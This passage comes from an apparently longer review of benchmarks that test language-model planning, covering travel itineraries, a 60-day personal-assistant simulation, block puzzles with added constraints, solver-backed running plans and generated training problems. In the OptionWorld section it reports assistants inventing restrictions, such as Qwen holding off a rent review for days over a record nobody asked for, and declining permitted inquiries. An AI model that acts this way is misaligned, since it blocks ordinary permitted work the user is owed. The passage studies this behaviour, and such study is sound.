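| Hard, vague requests | Stays vague until the agent asks or gets it wrong | 20 | 0 |
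| Hard, two plans | Switches between two itineraries or merges them | 36 | 10 |
| All | | 45 | 18.5 |

The four hard sets average 6% under the strict rule. But they also have more conditions (11 to 14) and longer trips, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the user's behaviour.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a strict success rate of 10.0% when it received its requirements in a single turn and 10.8% when it received them over a conversation. Under the loose rule, it did somewhat better with a single turn (46.3%) than with a conversation (40.0%). For this model, the conversation itself made little difference to whole-plan success. The user's complaints mattered more, as strict success fell to 5.0% when the simulated user no longer pointed out mistakes. Part of an agent's score therefore depends on the user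 checking its work.

Shen and colleagues found that conversations lowered scores most on conditions that apply to the whole plan, such as the order of sights, where agents scored about 10 points higher in a single turn. Scores on local conditions, such as a cuisine or a cancellation policy, fell little because the agent could fix them one at a time.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether an agent can decide when to plan. At each of the 570 turns in its 153 conversations, the agent must write a full itinerary, ask a question or explain that no solution exists. The agent knows the traveller's profile, but the user's needs or the weather may change along the way. The grader uses a hidden record of every condition still in force to check whether an itinerary follows the newest request and still respects the older ones.

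On Trip+, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of 18 models overall, chose the right kind of response in 85% of turns. It scored 74% on meeting new requests and 77% on continuing to meet earlier ones. These scores are average pass rates, and Trip+ doesn't report how many itineraries met every condition. In conversations where the user's needs kept changing, the model's score on earlier requests fell to 71% by the fourth turn. In the longest conversations, an ambiguous message at the third turn cut its score on new requests to 41%.

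The scores for itinerary quality cover only turns where a model correctly chose to write a plan. Qwen3.5-122B chose the right response in 34% of turns, but its plans scored nearly as well on average as those of Gemma 4 31B, which chose correctly in 90%.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the plans suited the traveller. Gemini 3.1 Pro's itineraries handled dates, hotels and budgets well, but 99% of them had some problem with pace, such as too little rest. A check that almost every plan fails does little to separate good plans from bad ones. But this one covers something that most of the benchmarks above miss, since an agent that fills every gap in the day with another sight would do well on them.

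### Sixty days of follow-through

All these agents finish by handing over a plan. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October by a different group from the *DeepPlanning* team, gives no credit for the plan itself. An assistant looks after someone's insurance, housing, work and family matters for 60 simulated days. It gets no list of tasks, so it must notice problems itself, for instance that an insurer reports a premium as unpaid although an earlier bank receipt shows the payment. It then has to get the necessary permission, contact the right people and act before day 37. A task succeeds only when feedback confirms that the assistant resolved the problem or kept the user's options open.

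An itinerary can be judged as soon as the agent submits it, but here a sensible step may be impossible on day 10 and possible on day 15, so the assistant has to remember to try again. Most of the systems start a new conversation each day with only their saved notes, reminders and feedback from earlier days, though they can look up old records.

Each of the eight simulated worlds has 24 tasks, for a total of 192. Six systems each attempted every task three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks that reached each stage.

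| System | Understood the problem in time | Took a valid action | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 57.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.3 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 23.6 |

Astra and DeepSeek understood problems in time equally often, but Astra acted on more of them. Astra ran in different software from the other five models, which may explain some of its lead. Grok solved fewer than half of the problems it understood in time.

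The systems failed 2,096 of 3,456 attempts. In 1,038 of these failures (49.5%), the assistant had obtained all the key facts before the deadline, though it might have lost them later. For the five systems that shared the same software, the researchers had the model's inputs from two of the three runs, so they checked the input at the model's last chance to act. It still contained the key facts in 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5%).

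Reviewers then looked for the main cause of each failure. They set aside 160 that came only from normal limits, such as quotas, and gave each of the other 1,936 one label:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts not found, not combined or not kept | 30.2% |
| Available action not taken, or not adapted | 21.3% |
| Restriction that the assistant invented | 18.9% |
| Mistaken record of what is done or pending | 6.4% |
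| Faulty execution | 2.0% |
| Not clear from the record | 21.3% |

Missing information is the largest single cause of failure, but inaction and invented restrictions together cause more. The causes vary by system, with missing or scattered facts accounting for 46.3% of Claude Fable 5.1's failures but only 13.7% of Grok's. Nearly half of Grok's failures come from poor choices of action.

A restriction that an assistant invents can last for days because the assistant writes it down. On day 19, Qwen's request for a rent review came back with a message that the evidence didn't match the procedure. The message didn't mention a missing record, but Qwen assumed there was one and saved a note to retry once it arrived. On day 24, Qwen reported that it was still waiting.

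Some tasks may have been too hard. The five systems with shared software all failed the same 24 tasks in every run. The researchers checked each of these tasks and found a way to complete it, but this doesn't prove that an assistant could complete all of them together within its daily limits.

The researchers also resumed some failed runs from a saved point and gave the assistant help. In two of three cases where Gemini lacked facts, adding them raised its successes from zero to three out of three attempts in each. The third case was mostly inconclusive. In a separate test, Qwen3-Max received a note that wrongly banned it from contacting anyone. It made the permitted inquiry in all 60 trials when the researchers corrected the note, and in 5 of 60 when they did not.

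Reminders helped less. In two cases, the researchers prompted an assistant that already had the facts to consider following up, retrying or taking another permitted route. In each case, it acted in one of three attempts. One of these two attempts succeeded. In the other, the assistant sent its inquiry on day 22, the last day allowed, and carried out the solution on day 27.

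## What a score says about the ability to plan

In Sharma and Sharma's scheduling test, GPT-5.5 had to write out each finished schedule without tools, and it produced a workable one for only 4% of the hardest projects. It may have been unable to find a schedule, it may have had a sound method but made one slip among many entries, or it may have lacked a few lines of code that any human scheduler would have used. Researchers have defended all three explanations for low planning scores, and each implies a different way to raise the score.

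### Three explanations for a low score

The best-known argument that language models cannot plan is *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a position paper that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published in February 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared. They argue that a language model has approximate knowledge of many things, including what plans look like, and that people mistake this knowledge for the ability to produce a plan that works. They propose that a model suggest candidate plans and a separate program verify them using a formal description of the task.

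The other two explanations came out of a debate in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles and found that the models' accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves. A model that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would write a fully correct list of moves only 36% of the time.

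Two replies, both cited in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the collapse to the test. Lawsen objected that a long solution can exceed the amount of text a model can output, so a model that can't print all the moves looks as if it failed to find them. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan called the collapse an "agentic gap", meaning that models fail when a test limits them to text and doesn't let them run code.

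| If the model... | this should help | and this should hurt |
|---|---|---|
| cannot plan | a solver that does the searching | unfamiliar names or a new rule, even in a short plan |
| plans but makes slips | a shorter output | longer plans, in proportion to their length |
| lacks tools | letting the same model run code and check its plan | having to calculate in text |

All three could be true of different models, or of one model on different tasks.

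### One extra sentence

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds one sentence, about 16 words long on average, to each puzzle in two sets of 100. The model rearranges stacks of up to 15 blocks in one set and moves through a house of up to 11 rooms to find a coin in the other.

The models worked either as planners, writing the list of actions themselves, or as "formalizers", describing the puzzle in a formal language so that a solver could find the actions. The main language was PDDL, a standard one for planning problems, in which the model defines the objects, the starting position, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. Another program then checked each plan against a correct description that the researchers had written, so any valid plan counted.

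The extra sentence can make the plan longer, shorter or impossible. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the model must reverse the red and blue blocks. This takes four actions. If the sentence requires the yellow block to move immediately after the red one, the plan takes six. If it changes the goal to having all three blocks on the table, the plan takes two. If it forbids stacks more than one block high, no plan exists.

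The table shows the percentage of block puzzles solved. In the formalizer columns, the model described the original puzzle, edited that description to add the new sentence, and had up to three tries to fix errors the software reported.

| Model | Planner, original | Planner, with sentence | Formalizer, original | Formalizer, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 59 | 97 | 76 |
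| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 75 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92 | 48 | 66 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 47 | 8 | 60 | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 27 | 24 |

Slips in writing explain little of Gemini's loss, because it could write long plans without error. As a planner, it still solved 97% of a further set of puzzles with 50 blocks each. One of these puzzles starts with a tower of 45 blocks, which takes at least 88 actions just to dismantle. With the extra sentence, Gemini's score on this set fell to 42%. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 91% to 44% when the puzzles grew, even without the extra sentence. Either slips or a harder search could explain that drop.

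Like Valmeekam and colleagues before them, Huang and colleagues disguised the names in the block puzzles, using placeholders such as "action3" or "object1", which doesn't make the plans any longer. When the models were used as planners, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning fell from 92% to 33% and DeepSeek-R1 from 91% to 24%, while Gemini lost only ten points. Kambhampati and colleagues would expect the two DeepSeek results from models that rely on having seen many block puzzles.

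If models fail because they can't search, a solver should help, and it did on the puzzles with placeholder names. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning solved all of them as a formalizer. The extra sentence cut its score to about 30%, although the solver still did all the searching. Huang and colleagues found that after models fixed the reported errors, the remaining ones were mainly faulty encodings of the new rule. Part of the loss therefore comes from turning a sentence into a precise condition, which a model has to do whether it plans by itself or uses a solver.

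The size of the drop calls for some caution because some of the altered puzzles have no solution. Planners are prompted for "the plan that would solve this problem" without being told that there may not be one, so a model that follows the prompt will invent a plan. The paper doesn't give the number of impossible puzzles. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### A running plan from a solver

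Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRun*, leave even less of the plan to the model. A runner asks for a training plan of several weeks in ordinary language. The model translates the request into calls to a ready-made planning program, and a solver fills in the type and distance of each day's run. The solver already contains the safety rules, so the model can't leave one out. Five rules apply to every plan:

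- no more than two hard sessions a week
- no hard sessions on consecutive days
- a maximum distance for each week
- no more than half of the week's distance in one day
- no more than 10% of the week's distance in hard sessions

The SafeRun evaluation used 400 cases, pairing each of 100 requests with four of ten invented runners. It compared SafeRun with two alternatives: a model that had the rules in its prompt and wrote the plan directly, and a model that wrote and ran its own code. A rule-based program checked safety, and a judge model scored how well each plan followed the request, from 0 to 100.

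| Model | Safe plans, direct (%) | Safe plans, own code (%) | Safe plans, SafeRun (%) | Request followed, direct | Request followed, own code | Request followed, SafeRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8 | 96.2 | 100 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 58.8 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| Average of five models | 79.1 | 97.6 | 100 | 69.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

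GPT-5 broke the rules in only one of 400 plans, so it needed no help with them. Qwen3.5 broke them in 38% of the plans it wrote directly but in only 0.5% of those it produced with code. It evidently understood the rules well enough to program them, so its low score without tools understated what it could do.

One case shows how the direct plans fail. A runner with a 10-kilometre race in two months wants eight weeks of 50 km each, with five runs a week, including one hard session at "threshold" pace. The direct plan has only four runs and 35 km a week. Its 5 km threshold run is therefore 14.3% of the weekly distance, which breaks the 10% rule in all eight weeks. The same run would be exactly 10% of a 50 km week, so the missing distance caused the safety violations as well as the missed target. SafeRun's plan has five runs totalling 50.0 km in each of the two printed weeks.

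### What a solver can guarantee

A solver guarantees that every plan it returns meets every condition in the formal problem it receives. A solver that searches exhaustively can also prove that no plan exists, or that a plan is the best one by a stated measure.

The solver doesn't check whether the formal problem matches the request. Suppose a model misread "50 km per week" as 50 km in total. The solver could return eight weeks of 6.25 km each, and the plan would satisfy all five safety rules. In one of the coin puzzles, the agent starts in a kitchen, with the coin in a pantry to the east and a corridor to the west. The added sentence requires the agent to visit the corridor before the pantry. If the model's description doesn't block the move into the pantry until the agent has entered the corridor, the solver sends the agent straight to the coin, which solves the original puzzle but breaks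 the added requirement.

Conversely, a plan can satisfy a condition by luck even though the model never encoded it. Huang and colleagues checked 20 plans for this, found no cases and called the rate negligible, but a sample of 20 only rules out rates above about 14%.

The rules can also contain mistakes. SafeRun's published rules allow two hard sessions a week, but according to the tool description given to the model, the solver allows only one. If the description is right, the solver rejects some plans that the benchmark counts as safe. Chen and colleagues took the rules from a coaching book and note that they may need adjusting, so a safety score of 100% shows that the plans follow these rules but doesn't measure injuries. The judge model also flagged that the eight-week plan has no lighter final week before the race. The runner hadn't asked for one, and nobody had programmed it.

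SafeRun averaged 81.5 for following the request, only slightly above the 80.3 for models that wrote their own code. The benchmark also omits requests that conflict with the safety rules, where a solver's ability to detect that no plan exists would matter most.

### The same model with more help

Most planning tasks have no ready-made solver, but a model can still get help. Choi and colleagues used one language model in several roles for TravelPlanner. One instance searches for facts, another lists the constraints, including those the user never stated, and a third writes the plan. A checker reviews the plan, and if it decides that no valid plan is possible with the facts found so far, an adviser suggests what else to search for.

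With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the validation requests, a simple search followed by one attempt at a plan succeeded 20.6% of the time. One round of checking raised this to 29.4%, and three rounds to 31.1%. Allowing new searches raised it to 44.4%, so more than half of the plans still failed. Because the model was the same throughout, the score from its first attempt understated its ability. Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that language models can verify their own plans, but here checking by a language model helped.

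In a later test with live web searches, the researchers told each system which constraints its plan had broken and let it revise. After three turns, the pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9%. A standard agent that alternates between reasoning and searching reached 58.9% with the same feedback.

The *HiMAP-Travel* system reduces how much each instance of the model has to read. A coordinator divides the trip into days and suggests a budget for each, and separate instances plan the days in parallel. Ordinary code keeps a shared record of spending, venues and means of transport, and rejects any choice that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant. HiMAP-Travel succeeded on 52.7% of test requests, while a comparison system that plans the days one after another, with the same 8-billion-parameter model, training method and search tools, succeeded on 44.0%.

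On five-day trips, the day-by-day planner kept to the budget 98% of the time on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5, while HiMAP-Travel kept to it 91% of the time on day 5. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing text, which draws the model's attention away from the budget it read at the start. Some of the decline may be arithmetic, though, because a planner that overspends every day exceeds the total only near the end. Removing the code that enforces the budget and the other shared limits from HiMAP-Travel lowered its validation score by 9.6 points, so a tool that does little more than keep a running record accounts for much of the system's advantage.

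*CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent even more help. Its three tasks are to assign uses to plots of land, add roads to a network and place charging stations, using real map data from Chinese cities. In each task, the agent must choose a set of actions from dozens to hundreds of options, within limits such as a budget. In the full setting, the agent can read the data files, run its own code, and submit draft plans to the program that grades the final answer. The table compares this setting with text-only planning for the same DeepSeek model, without extra training.

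| Task | Feasible plans, text only | Feasible plans, full setting | Quality, text only | Quality, full setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | 22.2% | 95.7% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Roads | 27.8% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Charging stations | 17.2% | 98.2% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

This is strong evidence that a low score can come from missing tools. But an agent that can submit drafts to the grader can keep correcting a plan until it passes, and such trial and error should produce nearly perfect feasibility. Human planners have spreadsheets and maps, but they rarely have a program that checks in advance whether the final plan will be accepted.

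Plan quality improved less. Conventional search programs, written for each task, produced better plans than an untrained DeepSeek-V4 agent in eight of nine comparisons. Tools also did little for a weak model. In the same full setting, Qwen3-8B produced feasible plans only 15% to 23% of the time before training and 100% of the time after it.

Strong reasoning models may gain less from checking. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles without checking and 33.3%, or four more puzzles, when it could check and revise its work. Models without built-in reasoning gained up to 30 points. Supplying facts isn't always enough either, since GPT-5.2's WorldTravel score didn't change when it was given them.

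### A test that gets harder when a model passes

A high score leaves open how far the ability extends beyond the test. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, designed PlanningBench both to test models and to train them. Twenty annotators and a team of researchers sorted real planning work into more than 30 types of task, each with its own set of constraints at three levels. Basic constraints include time windows and capacity limits, medium ones include fairness between staff, and hard ones include recognising that a request is impossible.

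Three language models then produce the problems in a loop:

1. The first model draws one to three basic constraints, up to two medium ones and at most one hard one. It writes a complete problem with a checklist.
2. The second model tries to solve it.
3. The third marks the answer against the checklist.
4. If the answer passes every check, the loop keeps the type of task but makes medium and hard constraints more likely, and starts again.

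In the last step, the program multiplies the probability of a basic constraint by a number below 1 and the other two probabilities by numbers above 1, then rescales all three to add up to 1. For example, multipliers of 0.61, 1.65 and 1.65 change probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 27%, 44% and 29%. In an audit, annotators found that 86% of the generated problems needed little or no revision, and the other 14% needed corrections to errors in the source.

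The loop makes problems harder for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that tries to solve them. What appears to be the same model solved only 12.2% of the final test, so part of its low score comes from how the problems were selected.

The test has 467 problems, which models must solve without tools. The best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 63.2% and passed 92.4% of checks on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 53.3% and passed 88.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning solved 37.1% and passed 80.2%.

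Problems with more checks were harder to solve completely, but the solve rate fell less than it would if errors were independent. GPT-5.4 solved 63.4% of problems with two to six checks and 40.0% of those with 15 or more. If it passed each check independently 92.4% of the time, it would solve about 73% of problems with four checks and 30% of those with 15. Gemini solved only 62.1% of the problems that had a single check, far below its average pass rate per check. A single check can cover a whole plan, such as by requiring the cheapest possible schedule. This supports Zhao and colleagues' complaint that counting requirements is a poor way to measure difficulty.

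They also sorted the failures by cause. Wrong calculations or assignments made up 61% to 84% of failures, depending on the model, and omitted constraints made up 4% to 20%. Formatting errors were rare. The largest category combines poor choices with faulty arithmetic that a calculator would prevent, and a test that forbids tools can't separate the two.

### Learning to plan or learning the templates

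Zhao and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on 300 of their problems by reinforcement learning, using the checklists to score its attempts. For comparison, they trained a second copy on a similar number of problems that the same annotators had written from scratch. The first two rows of the table give whole-plan success rates on travel benchmarks, averaged over three subsets of each benchmark. Collie tests whether a model can write text that meets precise constraints.

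| Test | Before training | After human-written problems | After generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 28.9 | 33.9 | 46.9 |
| ChinaTravel | 50.9 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Collie | 38.3 | 42.3 | 53.2 |

Zhao and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the model learned more than fixed templates. None of the three tests supplied training problems, and 300 examples are too few to cover many situations. But their generator produces 30-odd types of problem, including travel itineraries with budgets, reservations and user preferences. The model may therefore have trained on the same kind of task as TravelPlanner's, though not on its specific requests. Retraining without any travel problems and testing on TravelPlanner again would help to settle this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

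The gain on Collie can't come from travel templates. It suggests that the model learned to keep track of conditions and check that its answer meets them. This general skill is useful in planning, but a model can have it without being able to foresee that an early choice will block a later one.

Training also helped less with another generated set, whose problems less often had one clearly best solution. It raised the average score on three general instruction tests by 0.75 points, compared with 7.06 points for the main set. An early batch of about 1,000 problems produced no clear gains and made the model worse at following general instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that when many answers earn partial credit, training rewards a model for meeting separate requirements even if it never produces a complete plan.

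Training on a benchmark's own kind of request can outweigh general ability. The small model in *HiMAP-Travel* trained for 100 passes over TravelPlanner's 45 training requests. It far outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training and solved 35.0% of the test requests in the system built by Choi and colleagues. HiMAP-Travel did almost equally well on the validation and test sets, so it had not simply memorised requests. But both sets use the same database and the same 13 kinds of check, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind of condition.

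The trained agent from Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation. Its test areas differed from its training areas, but the three tasks and their scoring rules were the same.

Gemini 3 Flash also had a nearly perfect score on ordinary block puzzles, but adding one new sentence lowered it by 39 points. Adding a similar sentence to TravelPlanner requests, such as a rule against visiting museums on consecutive days, would show whether these trained models can plan around a condition that was not in their training.
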